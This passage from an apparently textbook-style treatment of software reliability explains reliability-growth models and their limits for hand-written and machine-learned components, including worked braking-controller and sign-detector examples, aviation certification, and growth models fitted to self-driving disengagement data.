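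## How do reliability-growth models forecast failures?

Littlewood and colleagues' limit concerns the step from one version to the next, whereas reliability-growth models cover a whole series of corrections. Testers run a program much as its users would, record how long it runs before each failure, and remove the fault responsible. If the program is improving, the gaps between failures tend to get longer, and the model extends this trend to forecast later failures. The classical models were designed for hand-written software, so the examples here concern the braking controller's code, not the network that detects the signs.

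### Two models with equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda published their model in 1972, and Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, counts it among the first. A program starts with *N* faults, and each causes failures at the same constant rate φ. In a short period of use Δ, any one fault therefore has a probability of about φΔ of causing a failure. For several faults these small probabilities add up. Once testers have removed *i* faults, *N* − *i* are left, and the program's failure rate is

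λᵢ = φ(*N* − *i*)

Every correction lowers the failure rate by the same amount, φ. The average wait for the next failure is 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the current failure rate. If there are 20 faults and each adds φ = 0.005 failures per hour, testers wait an average of 10 hours for the first failure, 20 hours for the eleventh and 200 hours for the last.

The expected number of faults remaining after *t* hours depends on the probability that a single fault stays hidden that long. If the *t* hours are split into *n* short periods, this probability is about (1 − φ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−φ*t*) as the periods get shorter. On average, *N*e^(−φ*t*) faults are still in the program after *t* hours.

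Goel and Okumoto reached the same curve in 1979 by a different route. They write μ(*t*) for the expected number of failures by time *t*, and *a* for the expected number if testing went on forever. New failures arrive at a rate proportional to the expected number of faults not yet found:

dμ/d*t* = *b*(*a* − μ)

The remainder *a* − μ thus shrinks by a constant proportion per hour. Since μ is zero at the start, the remainder is *a*e^(−*bt*), and

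μ(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

The slope of this curve is the failure rate, λ(*t*) = *ab*e^(−*bt*), where *b* corresponds to φ. Unlike *N*, which is a fixed whole number, *a* is an average total. The actual number of failures varies around μ(*t*) according to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. Musa's basic model, also widely used, has the same form but measures time as the processor time the program has used.

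Suppose *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.005 per hour for the braking controller. At the start, the failure rate is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 per hour. After 300 hours, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so testers should have found 15.5 faults, with about 4.5 remaining. The failure rate is down to 0.022 per hour, or one failure in 45 hours. To see when it reaches 10⁻⁹ per hour, the objective for a catastrophic failure condition, one solves

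0.1 × e^(−0.005*t*) = 10⁻⁹

which gives *t* = ln(10⁸)/0.005, or about 3,700 hours. That is five months of continuous testing. By then the expected number of remaining faults is 0.0000002, so the model leaves a chance of one in five million that the program contains any fault at all.

Testers have to estimate *a* and *b* from the failures they have seen. Say they record 11 failures in the first 150 hours and 5 in the next 150. Under the model, the second count should be e^(−150*b*) times the first, so *b* is about 0.0053 and *a* = 11/(1 − 5/11), or about 20. They have found 16 faults and expect about 4 more. If one failure had come a little later, making the counts 10 and 6, the same calculation would give *a* = 25 and 9 faults still to find.

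### What the models take for granted

Both models need a finite set of faults, since otherwise there would be no total to subtract from.

Reliability-growth models also need a stable operational profile. A fault's rate is the probability per hour that somebody uses the program in a way that triggers it, so the rate depends on how the program is used as well as on its code. The controller's missing instruction, which leaves "already warned" set after the first alert, causes no failure in taxi runs with one No Entry sign. If testers spend 300 hours on such runs and then add a second sign, the fault's rate jumps from zero. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it could run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

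This assumption also conflicts with good testing practice. Testers who want to find faults quickly try extreme values and unusual sequences, but forecasting failures in normal service requires tests that reflect normal use, most of which reveal no faults.

The models assume that failures are independent, so that one fault neither triggers nor hides another. Daniels and Tudor object that faults cluster. In a numerical library that Hopkins and Hatton examined, about 80% of the components had no known defect. If faults are concentrated in a few components, finding one is a reason to look for more nearby, but in the Jelinski-Moranda model it only reduces the number of remaining faults by one.

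Finally, correction must be immediate and perfect. Testers who leave a fault in place for a week may record the same failure several times, and a careless correction can add a fault that was not among the original *N*.

Another assumption, probably the least realistic, is that all faults cause failures at the same rate. A fault in the code that handles every image will be noticed within minutes, but one that needs a sensor dropout during the second alert of a taxi run could stay hidden for years.

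### Faults with different rates

Littlewood's 1981 model drops the assumption of equal rates and draws each fault's rate from a gamma distribution. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures early, so testers remove them first, and early corrections therefore improve reliability more than later ones. A fault that has stayed hidden for a long time probably has a low rate, so the expected rate of each remaining fault falls as testing continues, even when nobody corrects anything.

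Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out the consequences of gamma-distributed rates. After *t* hours the expected failure rate is

λ(*t*) = *N*αβ / (1 + β*t*)^(α+1)

The average fault rate at the start is αβ. The fault rates are almost equal when the shape parameter α is very large, and they spread over many orders of magnitude when α is small.

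The controller again has 20 faults with an average rate of 0.005 per hour, but now α = 1, so many faults have rates well below the average and a few have rates far above it. After 300 hours, 8 faults remain instead of 4.5, but the failure rate is lower, at 0.016 per hour instead of 0.022, because the remaining faults have an average rate of only 0.002. After 3,700 hours, about one fault is left and the failure rate is 0.00027 per hour. The failure rate takes two million hours, about 230 years, to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour.

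The gamma distribution is itself a guess. Using it requires estimating two parameters as well as the number of faults, and Bishop and Bloomfield note that such estimates are usually unstable because the times between failures vary so much.

### A bound for any mixture of rates

Bishop and Bloomfield also avoid guessing the distribution. They ask how much a single fault, whatever its rate λ, can contribute to the program's failure rate after a time *T* in use.

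The fault survives this long with probability e^(−λ*T*). If it survives, it contributes λ, and if not, it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore λe^(−λ*T*). A fault with a very high rate has almost certainly gone by then, while one with a very low rate may still be there but hardly matters. The worst case lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

e^(−λ*T*)(1 − λ*T*) = 0

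so the contribution is greatest at λ = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*). No fault can contribute more than this on average, and *N* faults together cannot exceed

λ(*T*) ≤ *N*/(e*T*)

The derivation still assumes a stable profile, corrections that leave the remaining faults unchanged, and immediate, perfect repair. In a later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) also assume that the failure regions do not overlap, so that the rates can be summed.

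For the controller with *N* = 20 and 3,700 hours of use, the bound is about 0.002 failures per hour, while the Goel-Okumoto forecast for the same moment is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Assumed fault rates | Failure rate after 300 hours | Failure rate after 3,700 hours | Hours needed to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (Goel-Okumoto) | 0.022 | 0.000000001 | 3,700 |
| Gamma with α = 1 | 0.016 | 0.00027 | 2 million |
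| Worst case | 0.025 | 0.002 | 7.4 billion |

At 300 hours the three figures are close together. They separate later because the calculations imply different things about the faults still hidden. In the Goel-Okumoto example, each fault appears after 200 hours on average. By 3,700 hours, more than 18 times as long, each has a one in 100 million chance of remaining hidden. In the worst case, every fault has a rate of 1/3,700 per hour. Each then has a 37% chance of remaining at 3,700 hours, so about 7 of the 20 are left, and together they cause 0.002 failures per hour.

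A single slow fault can make the optimistic forecast far too low. Suppose 19 of the controller's faults each have a rate of 0.005 per hour and the last has a rate of 1/3,700 per hour. The slow fault has only an 8% chance of causing a failure in the first 300 hours, so the testers' records, on which the forecast is based, would look much the same as before. After 3,700 hours, the expected failure rate is about 0.0001 per hour, nearly all of it from the slow fault. This is 100,000 times the Goel-Okumoto figure.

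The bound is deliberately pessimistic, though perhaps not by much for real software. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is about four times too high if the fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. They later cite research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, and they use this distribution to derive a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

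The bound is also useful when some of its assumptions fail. If each fault must cause *d* failures before engineers diagnose it, the limit becomes *Nd*/(e*T*). A fault introduced by a bad correction has had less time to cause failures, but after enough further use the limit on its failure rate is close to that of the fault it replaced. If the program enters an untried mode, the failure rate can jump above the bound, but it should come down again after enough use of all the modes.

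A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to an average over many possible programs, so a particular program can do worse. If a program starts with one fault of rate 1/*T*, there is a 63% chance that the fault has gone and a 37% chance that the failure rate is still 1/*T*, nearly three times the bound.

The other limitation is that engineers have to estimate *N* before testing, for instance from the size of the code and the number of faults usually found in programs of that size. If the estimate is half the true value, the bound will also be half what it should be. The Goel-Okumoto model is much more sensitive to errors in *b*, since lowering *b* from 0.005 to 0.004 raises its forecast at 3,700 hours about thirtyfold. But if testers find a 21st fault in a program estimated to have 20, the bound is no longer valid, and Bishop and Bloomfield offer no standard way to revise it.

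### How well the forecasts have worked

A model can fit past failures closely and still forecast badly. Many comparative studies measure only the fit. In a large one, *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) collected 383,788 defect reports from 88 open-source projects and fitted nine models to the cumulative number of reports in each project. They scored each fit mainly by R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, where 1 is perfect.

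The log-logistic model had the highest average score, 0.979, and three others scored nearly as high. Goel-Okumoto scored 0.935, and its S-shaped variant, in which faults are harder to find at first, scored lowest, at 0.896. The nine models did not differ statistically significantly on another measure, which also penalises extra parameters.

High scores are easy to reach here because a cumulative count can only rise, and almost any smooth rising curve will follow it fairly well. The Duane model, which puts no limit on the number of faults, scored 0.963, better than Goel-Okumoto, so a good fit does not show that a program has a finite number of faults. Mičko and colleagues acknowledge that the data also break most of the models' assumptions, because contributors keep adding code, repairs take time and introduce new faults, and the reports are only a proxy for faults, which nobody has counted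 separately.

Earlier studies of open-source software, each covering one to eight projects, reached conflicting conclusions. Several found that the Weibull model fitted best, while one group considered the traditional models largely unsuitable and proposed a new one. Rahmani and colleagues found that, in their five projects, the Weibull model fitted past failures best but was the least accurate at predicting later ones.

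Brocklehurst and Littlewood, quoted in Pai's survey, concluded that no model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a particular program. Different models often give conflicting predictions from the same data, and sometimes they all give the same wrong prediction. *Software Metrics*, a textbook with contributions by Littlewood, also recommends no single technique without reservation.

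Bishop and Bloomfield judge that growth models tend to work over the short term, but not for periods of use many times longer than the testing so far. We would expect this from the controller example. After 300 hours, the next few failures will mostly come from the kinds of faults testers have already seen, whereas a forecast for 3,700 hours depends on faults they have not seen.

They tested their bound on three sets of data. The first came from PODS, an experiment in which three separately written programs contained 31 distinct faults between them. The test inputs followed a known and stable distribution, so the main assumptions held. Most times to failure were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault.

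In the second set, two of Musa's collections of industrial failure data, the average time between failures varied widely and sometimes fell below the bound, perhaps because use of the programs kept changing. Over the longer term, it agreed reasonably well with the bound. The third set came from Tropico-R telephone exchanges. Their average time between failures was at times more than ten times the bound, then dropped when engineers installed exchanges at new sites with different patterns of use.

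For the exchange software, Bishop and Bloomfield also tried a version that combines gamma-distributed rates with the initial failure rate in service. Starting from about one failure a day, it predicted the later rate of about one a year to within a factor of three, which is a good result over such a range. However, they chose *N* with hindsight, using the actual total for PODS and about one and a half times the number of known faults for the others. Engineers do not have that information when they forecast before release.

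Reliability-growth models have had some success with critical software. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) applied reliability prediction to the Space Shuttle's flight software, along with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing. He presents the predictions as a way to increase trust in the software, a more modest use than demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

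### Why DO-178C gives no credit for reliability models

The doubts about long-range forecasts matter most in aviation, where the strictest reliability objectives are far beyond what testers can observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined growth models at NASA's Langley Research Center and concluded that they do not remove the need for excessive testing. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, their extrapolations implied a test time of roughly the mission length divided by the acceptable probability of failure. For a one-hour flight and a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly considers that only relatively modest reliability levels can be scientifically justified.

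DO-178C, the 2011 software standard, reflects this view. It mentions published methods that predict reliability from factors such as software structure or the rate at which testers detect defects, which is what growth models use. It offers no guidance on these methods because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). An applicant therefore has no accepted way to use a growth forecast as evidence of compliance, and a forecast of 10⁻⁹ does not replace any of the required reviews or tests.

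The standard also rules out inferring a failure rate from the assurance level to which software was developed, so the safety assessment cannot assume that level A software fails once in a billion hours.

The predecessor, DO-178B of 1992, took the same general position on reliability models, and Daniels and Tudor describe the later changes to its core document as minimal. By contrast, IEC 61508, the general safety standard used in other industries, recommends probabilistic testing of software, although it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

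Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation approach and go further than DO-178C. They argue that statistical models of software failure are generally flawed because a program's chance of failure changes from run to run, depending on stored values, earlier runs and a changing environment. They accept that the chance may stay constant for a simple function with no memory and a well-understood pattern of use. Their objection is strongest against models that treat every run as an identical trial. The Jelinski-Moranda model lets the failure rate change with each correction but holds it constant in between, so it could not account for the leap-year fault either. Daniels and Tudor favour mathematical proof instead, and Tudor's company sells tools for it.

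They also write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. This safety record supports the process as a whole but does not give a failure rate for any one program. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, by their account, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. Testers who judged its outputs against those requirements would have recorded no failure, so a growth model fitted to their results would not have reflected the danger.

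## Where does the assumption of a fixed, countable set of faults fail?

The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models both subtract the faults testers have found from a total. This makes sense only if people can tell one fault from another, each fault stays in the program until someone removes it, no new faults appear, and the number can fall to zero. Hand-written code such as the braking controller's meets these conditions well enough for short-term forecasts, but a trained model like the sign detector can violate any of them.

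### Counting failure regions

Suppose the detector misses 60 signs in a test, each on a different taxi run. To count faults, the developers have to sort the misses into groups. They already describe the operational design domain by light, weather, distance, viewing angle and sign design, so they could use these parameters. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Misses grouped by | Groups | Groups with only one miss |
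|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 0 |
| Light and weather | 9 | 2 |
| Light, weather, distance, angle and sign design | 41 | 30 |

All three groupings correctly describe the same 60 images. But someone who saw only three groups, each with many misses, would conclude that the developers had found nearly every fault, while someone who saw 41 groups, most with a single miss, would expect many more to be found. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes a similar ambiguity in the word "case", which can mean a whole driving situation or a change in one patch of an image.

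Geometry doesn't provide a natural grouping either. One could call two missed images neighbours if no pixel differs by more than some amount δ, then count the connected sets of neighbours. But the count depends on δ, ranging from almost as many sets as missed images when δ is tiny to a single set when δ is large enough.

In ordinary software, engineers can usually count faults by the corrections they make. If adding one missing instruction makes ten kinds of failure disappear, those failures had one fault in common. Retraining doesn't give such a clear count. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained on images from one cluster, they corrected only part of that cluster and also part of the others.

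### Faults that come and go

In the Jelinski-Moranda model, each correction removes exactly one fault, but retraining can also fix a weakness nobody was working on or introduce regression faults.

Retraining can even leave the original weakness in place. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suspects that end-to-end learning makes such behaviour hard to correct, but he says the cause is still unknown. The sign detector has a much narrower task, so its developers may have less trouble.

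Growth models can allow for failed corrections. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, reviews a version by Goel and Okumoto in which the failure rate after *i* corrections is φ(*N* − *pi*), where each correction removes *p* faults on average. With 20 faults and *p* = 0.9, ten corrections leave an average of 11 faults instead of 10. But this version still assumes a fixed initial total, and Yim objects to that assumption for online services, whose developers may release changes daily or weekly. Each release can add defects as well as remove them, possibly at different rates.

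A learned component that developers retrain repeatedly before it enters service has the same problem. Suppose each retraining corrects 40% of the current mispredictions but introduces new ones on 1% of inputs. If *p*ₖ is the misprediction rate after *k* retrainings, then

*p*ₖ₊₁ = 0.6 *p*ₖ + 0.01

The misprediction rate falls from 10% to 7%, 5.2% and then 4.1% over three retrainings, but it will never fall below 2.5%, because at that point each retraining introduces as many mispredictions as it corrects. A Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to the first few results would instead forecast a fall towards zero.

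### New conditions in service

A program's faults can stay the same while its operating conditions change. For example, if an airport replaces its sign lamps with LEDs that flicker in the camera's images, the detector might miss signs it used to find. The failure region already existed, but its inputs had zero probability before the change. The set of faults would be fixed if it included every failure region among all possible images, but most of those regions would never matter to an aircraft.

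Koopman (2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and each completes a billion miles of testing. The first car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testers see every kind about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testers see only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

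Both cars have a finite number of faults with equal rates, as in the Jelinski-Moranda model. Early testing cannot distinguish them, because after 10 million miles the expected number of different surprises is 9.5 for the first car and 10 for the second. A forecast based on those miles could be right for one car and very wrong for the other.

The second car faces what Koopman calls a heavy tail, a huge number of conditions that are individually very rare but together contribute much of the risk. Some involve an unfamiliar object, such as a stop sign that tells drivers to give way to jet fighters, which he has seen at naval air stations. Others combine familiar things in a way that changes their meaning. The car must respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a construction worker holding a movable one, although both scenes contain a person, a pole and a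 sign. Koopman considers the number of such conditions infinite for practical purposes, partly because the world keeps changing.

This conclusion is easier to reach because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and, equipment defects aside, treats every mistake as proof that the vehicle has met one. However, a rare condition does not have to cause a failure. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes the conditions for perception networks as long-tailed and possibly heavy-tailed, but adds that not every rare case is difficult, even if it was absent during development. The relevant tail includes only conditions the model handles wrongly, and it may be much shorter.

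It is uncertain how heavy the tail is, even for roads. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by test driving and fixing the failures they find. Taxiways have standard signs and fewer kinds of traffic than city streets, so the sign detector's tail may be lighter, but its developers would need evidence from many airports to show this.

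### Can the number of faults reach zero?

A program can in principle have no faults. In a 2012 paper, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby used this possibility to assess systems with two channels, such as a complex main program and a simple backup. They call a channel "possibly perfect" if it may have no faults that would ever make it fail. Assessors can then state a probability that the backup is not perfect, based on how simple it is and how thoroughly engineers have verified it.

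Let *p*_A be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and *q*_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The two can fail together only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the particular demand, so

Pr(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *q*_B

With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *q*_B = 10⁻², the limit is 10⁻⁵. Engineers could not simply multiply the failure probabilities of two imperfect channels, because both may be prone to fail on the same demands.

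Perfection also supports claims about long periods of service. A program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of completing any number of demands without a failure. A network with a known misprediction rate has no such lower bound. If it misses 6.1% of signs in single images, as in the earlier airport example, it has only about a 0.2% chance of detecting the sign in all of 100 independent images, and that chance keeps falling as the number of images grows.

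The learned component might still do better than its network, since the confirmation step tolerates some misses. The code for that step only counts detections, so it's simple enough to be possibly perfect. But if the network misses most signs at dusk, the component won't give the alert, even though the code counts correctly.

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, raise a related objection to growth models. They define reliability as the probability that a system works as intended for a stated period. Traditional software models let this probability approach 1 as testing continues, but an AI algorithm may have intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen, which adds a second stream of failures with a constant rate. If the first stream follows the Goel-Okumoto model, the total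 failure rate is

λ(*t*) = *ab*e^(−*bt*) + *c*

With *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.005 as before, and *c* = 0.01 per hour, the failure rate is 0.032 per hour after 300 hours. After 3,700 hours it has levelled off at 0.01, whereas Goel-Okumoto alone gave 10⁻⁹. The chance of 100 hours without a failure cannot exceed 37%.

Estimating *c* early is difficult. In the first 300 hours, the constant stream would cause about 3 failures and the declining one about 15.5, and developers couldn't tell from the failure times which stream caused a given failure. They would have to test for much longer, or estimate separately how many mispredictions no model could avoid.

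### Where a fixed count still works

These objections apply to the trained model. The classical assumption fits some of the material around the model much better, such as a finished dataset. Reviewers can count the label faults in it, and a corrected label stays correct, so the number could in principle reach zero. The count is no longer fixed if someone adds images or changes the labelling rule.

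Training code is ordinary software, and a mistake such as the swapped colour channels is a single fault in one place. Growth models could describe how often the training program fails as developers correct it, provided they stop adding features. The developers would also need a way to detect faults that do not stop the program.

Some trained models also have few enough possible inputs for developers to check them all. A network that receives four sensor readings, each with 256 possible values, has about 4.3 billion inputs. A computer testing a million per second would finish in 72 minutes, so developers could repeat the check after every retraining. If they know the right answer for each input, they can count the mispredictions exactly. The ACAS Xu networks come fairly close with five numerical inputs, but these are continuous, so they need proof rather than enumeration. By contrast, a greyscale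 image of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

### Models with infinitely many faults

Reliability engineers have long had models without a fixed total. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, developed one from experience with telephone software at Siemens. They assume an infinite number of faults, because corrections can be imperfect and updates bring new ones. Ordered from the most to the least frequent, the faults have the rates

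*p*ₙ = *p*₁ × *d*ⁿ⁻¹

Here *p*ₙ is the probability that the *n*th fault causes a failure in one use of the system. In past Siemens projects, *d* was between 0.92 and 0.96, so each fault was 4% to 8% less likely to cause a failure than the one before.

An infinite number of faults can have a finite total rate. If *p*₁ = 0.001 and *d* = 0.95, the rates add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.95), or 0.02 failures per use. If each fault is corrected as soon as it causes a failure, the rate falls to about 0.002 after 10,000 uses and about 0.0002 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in use reveals about 45 more faults and reduces the failure rate to a tenth. The Musa-Okumoto model, also widely used, has the same long-term pattern, in which failures never stop but their rate falls in inverse proportion to the time in use.

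Wagner and Fischer compared their model with four others on data from Siemens and the US Department of Defense. It performed consistently well, although other models did better on particular projects. They admit that their model's infinite number of faults is awkward, because calculating a forecast requires an upper limit. In the example, a limit of 300 faults would leave out a combined rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per use, which is negligible for a telephone exchange but not for a function with a target of 10⁻⁹.

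Power-law growth allows a slower improvement. Hong, Lian and colleagues give the failure rate as

λ(*t*) = (β/η)(*t*/η)^(β−1)

where η sets the time scale. If β is below 1, the rate falls for ever without reaching zero. With β = 0.7, it is proportional to *t*^(−0.3), so a tenfold increase in use only halves it.

A heavy tail can produce this pattern. Suppose the number of kinds of failure with a rate above λ is proportional to λ^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. After time *T*, testers have found and corrected most kinds with rates well above 1/*T* but few with rates well below it. The total rate of the remaining kinds is then proportional to *T*^(−(1−α)). With α = 0.7, this is again *T*^(−0.3). As α approaches zero, rare kinds become fewer, and the total rate falls almost as fast as in Wagner and Fischer's model.

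These models assume neither a finite total number of faults nor an eventual fault-free state, so they suit an open set of conditions better than Goel-Okumoto does. However, both still assume that the system only improves, so they cannot represent the rise in failure rate that can occur when a retraining run introduces many regression faults.

### Learning curves as forecasts

Developers can also relate the misprediction rate to the amount of training data instead of the time in use. They train the same network on, say, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 images, measure its misprediction rate each time, and fit a curve such as

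ε(*m*) = *k* × *m*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here ε is the misprediction rate, *m* is the number of training images, *k* and *b* describe the improvement, and *c* is the part of the rate that more data cannot remove. The curve does not require counting faults, since every point on it is a measured rate.

The forecasts can call for impractically large datasets. If the exponent is −0.3, chosen only as an illustration, and *c* is zero, reducing the misprediction rate to a tenth requires *m*^(−0.3) to fall to a tenth. The data must therefore grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150. A detector trained on 100,000 images would need about 215 million. Reducing the rate from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹ would take eight such steps and about 5 × 10²⁶ times the data.

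The illustration looks reasonable for images, given measured exponents. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported most exponents between about −0.07 and −0.35. For classifying ImageNet photographs, the exponent was about −0.31, so a tenfold improvement would take about 1,700 times the data. At −0.35, it would take about 720 times the data. For language models, the exponent was near −0.07, so a tenfold reduction would take nearly 200 trillion times the data, although that curve measured a loss rather than the rate of wrong outputs.

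Small errors in the fit can therefore greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. If the true exponent in the example is −0.25 instead of −0.3, the factor rises from 2,150 to 10,000. The estimate also rises if part of the rate cannot be removed. Suppose the rate is 10% and the target is 1%, but 0.5 percentage points are unavoidable. More data must then reduce the rest from 9.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 19, which takes about 18,300 times the data with an exponent of −0.3. If the unavoidable part exceeds 1%, no amount of data can reach the target.

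The curve also assumes that the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Developers who know that the detector is weak at dusk can do much better than the curve predicts by collecting dusk images. The forecast can also be too optimistic about performance in service, because a test set without flickering LED signs gives the same curve whether or not the detector can read them.

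### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Biologists who want to know whether they have seen most species in a forest can estimate this without knowing the total. The Good-Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the species they have seen exactly once. If testers have recorded *n* failures and *f*₁ kinds of failure appear only once among them, then

Pr(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ *f*₁/*n*

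A failure that is the only one of its kind in the record would have counted as new if all the others had been recorded first. The share of such failures therefore estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

The estimator would help distinguish Koopman's two cars. Suppose testers record surprises for 100 million miles without correcting any, so that kinds can recur. They will record about 100 surprises for each car. For the car with 100 kinds, about 37 kinds will appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new is 37%. For the car with 100,000 kinds, nearly all the surprises will be of different kinds, so the estimate is close to 100%. Testers could therefore tell the cars apart after a tenth of the planned billion miles, but not after the first 10 million, when the estimate would be above 90% for both.

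The result still depends on how developers group the failures. For the detector's 60 missed signs, the estimate is zero if they group by light, 2/60 (about 3%) if they group by light and weather, and 30/60 (50%) if they use all five parameters. These figures are compatible because each uses a different definition of a new kind of failure. Developers have to choose the grouping before they look at the result, preferably according to how they would correct each failure. If failures at dusk and failures in heavy rain need different corrections, they should count as different kinds.

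*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the probability of an unseen kind of failure. The bound is valid at any time, so testers can check it as results come in and stop when they like. The paper also covers test sessions with several failures, which the standard Good-Turing estimator cannot handle directly because it requires one label per observation.

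The experiments use more than one rule for deciding whether a failure is new. One rule counts a failure as new if its description is not similar enough to any earlier one. The bound held at least as often as guaranteed, but the true probability in that test was calculated with the same similarity rule. Another rule uses a language model to group failures that call for the same kind of mitigation. A valid bound removes the need to know the total number of kinds of failure, but people still have to justify the rule that separates them.

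Good-Turing and related estimators also need a stable operational profile and an unchanged model. Retraining may remove some kinds of failure and introduce others, so the developers have to start a new record. The estimate alone also does not give a failure rate. If the detector misses 6% of signs and half of those misses are of new kinds, then misses of new kinds occur for 3% of signs.

### Growth models fitted to AI systems

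Despite these objections, researchers have fitted growth curves to AI systems, mostly using data from road vehicles. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because its technology fails or the test driver needs to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed 479 disengagements that four companies' cars had between December 2017 and November 2019.

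They modelled each car's disengagement rate as λ₀(*t*) × *x*(*t*), where λ₀(*t*) is the rate per thousand miles and *x*(*t*) is the distance the car drove per day, in thousands of miles. For λ₀ they tried three standard growth models (Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a flexible spline curve. They compared the fits using a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters.

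Whether the number of events is finite in the long run can't be determined from the Waymo data. The Gompertz model, which implies a finite number, scored 2,769.70, and Musa-Okumoto, which implies an infinite number, scored 2,769.78, where lower is better. The spline scored clearly better, at 2,756.21. None of the three standard models fit Pony AI's record well, partly because all its early events came from two cars that drove very little.

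The fitted total is not a number of faults. Waymo's Gompertz parameters give a long-run total of about 86 events, which is the expected number for one hypothetical car that drives 1,000 miles every day forever. That is why the total can be lower than the 224 events the company had already reported.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same data with a simpler model that has no total. For each company, they let the expected number of disengagements in month *t* be

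exp(α + β*t*) × miles driven

so that β measures the monthly trend. They also widened the uncertainty where the counts varied more than chance alone would explain. The table shows both analyses:

| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at start and end (Hong, Min and colleagues) | Monthly change (Pan and colleagues) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% | No |
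| Cruise | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | constant at 0.6 | +0.8% | No |

The two analyses agree on Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox but differ on Waymo. Hong, Min and colleagues saw a declining rate, whereas Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. With so few events per month, the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

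Pan and colleagues' model avoids some of the objections to growth curves. It has no term for the number of faults, so it does not matter whether faults have an identity, persist or could reach zero. Retraining counts as a repair, and the model estimates only whether events become rarer afterwards. It also allows the event rate to rise, since β may be positive. However, it does not explain why a trend should continue. If Cruise's rate kept falling at the same pace, it would take between two and four years to fall to a tenth of its value, given the uncertainty in β. Two years of data give little support for a forecast of that length.

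A laboratory experiment more closely resembles the sign detector. According to Pan and colleagues, Faddi and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier, attacked it with small deliberate changes to the images, and counted misclassifications over repeated retraining. They then fitted growth models that included the learning rate and the strength and mix of the attacks. Including these factors improved the fit, but accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered, which would not happen if every correction helped. Because the experiment counted wrong outputs under chosen attacks, its curve shows resistance to those attacks, not a failure rate in service.

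Yim's study of online machine-learning services covers seven years of monthly outage counts. He compared the timing of outages with 56 standard statistical distributions but did not fit the growth models themselves. The best-fitting distributions had two parameters, which he takes as evidence against simple growth models with a fixed defect count. The monthly data support this only weakly, because a uniform distribution, in which outages arrive at a steady pace, also fitted well. The daily data distinguish better between distributions, but even the best one fitted them poorly.

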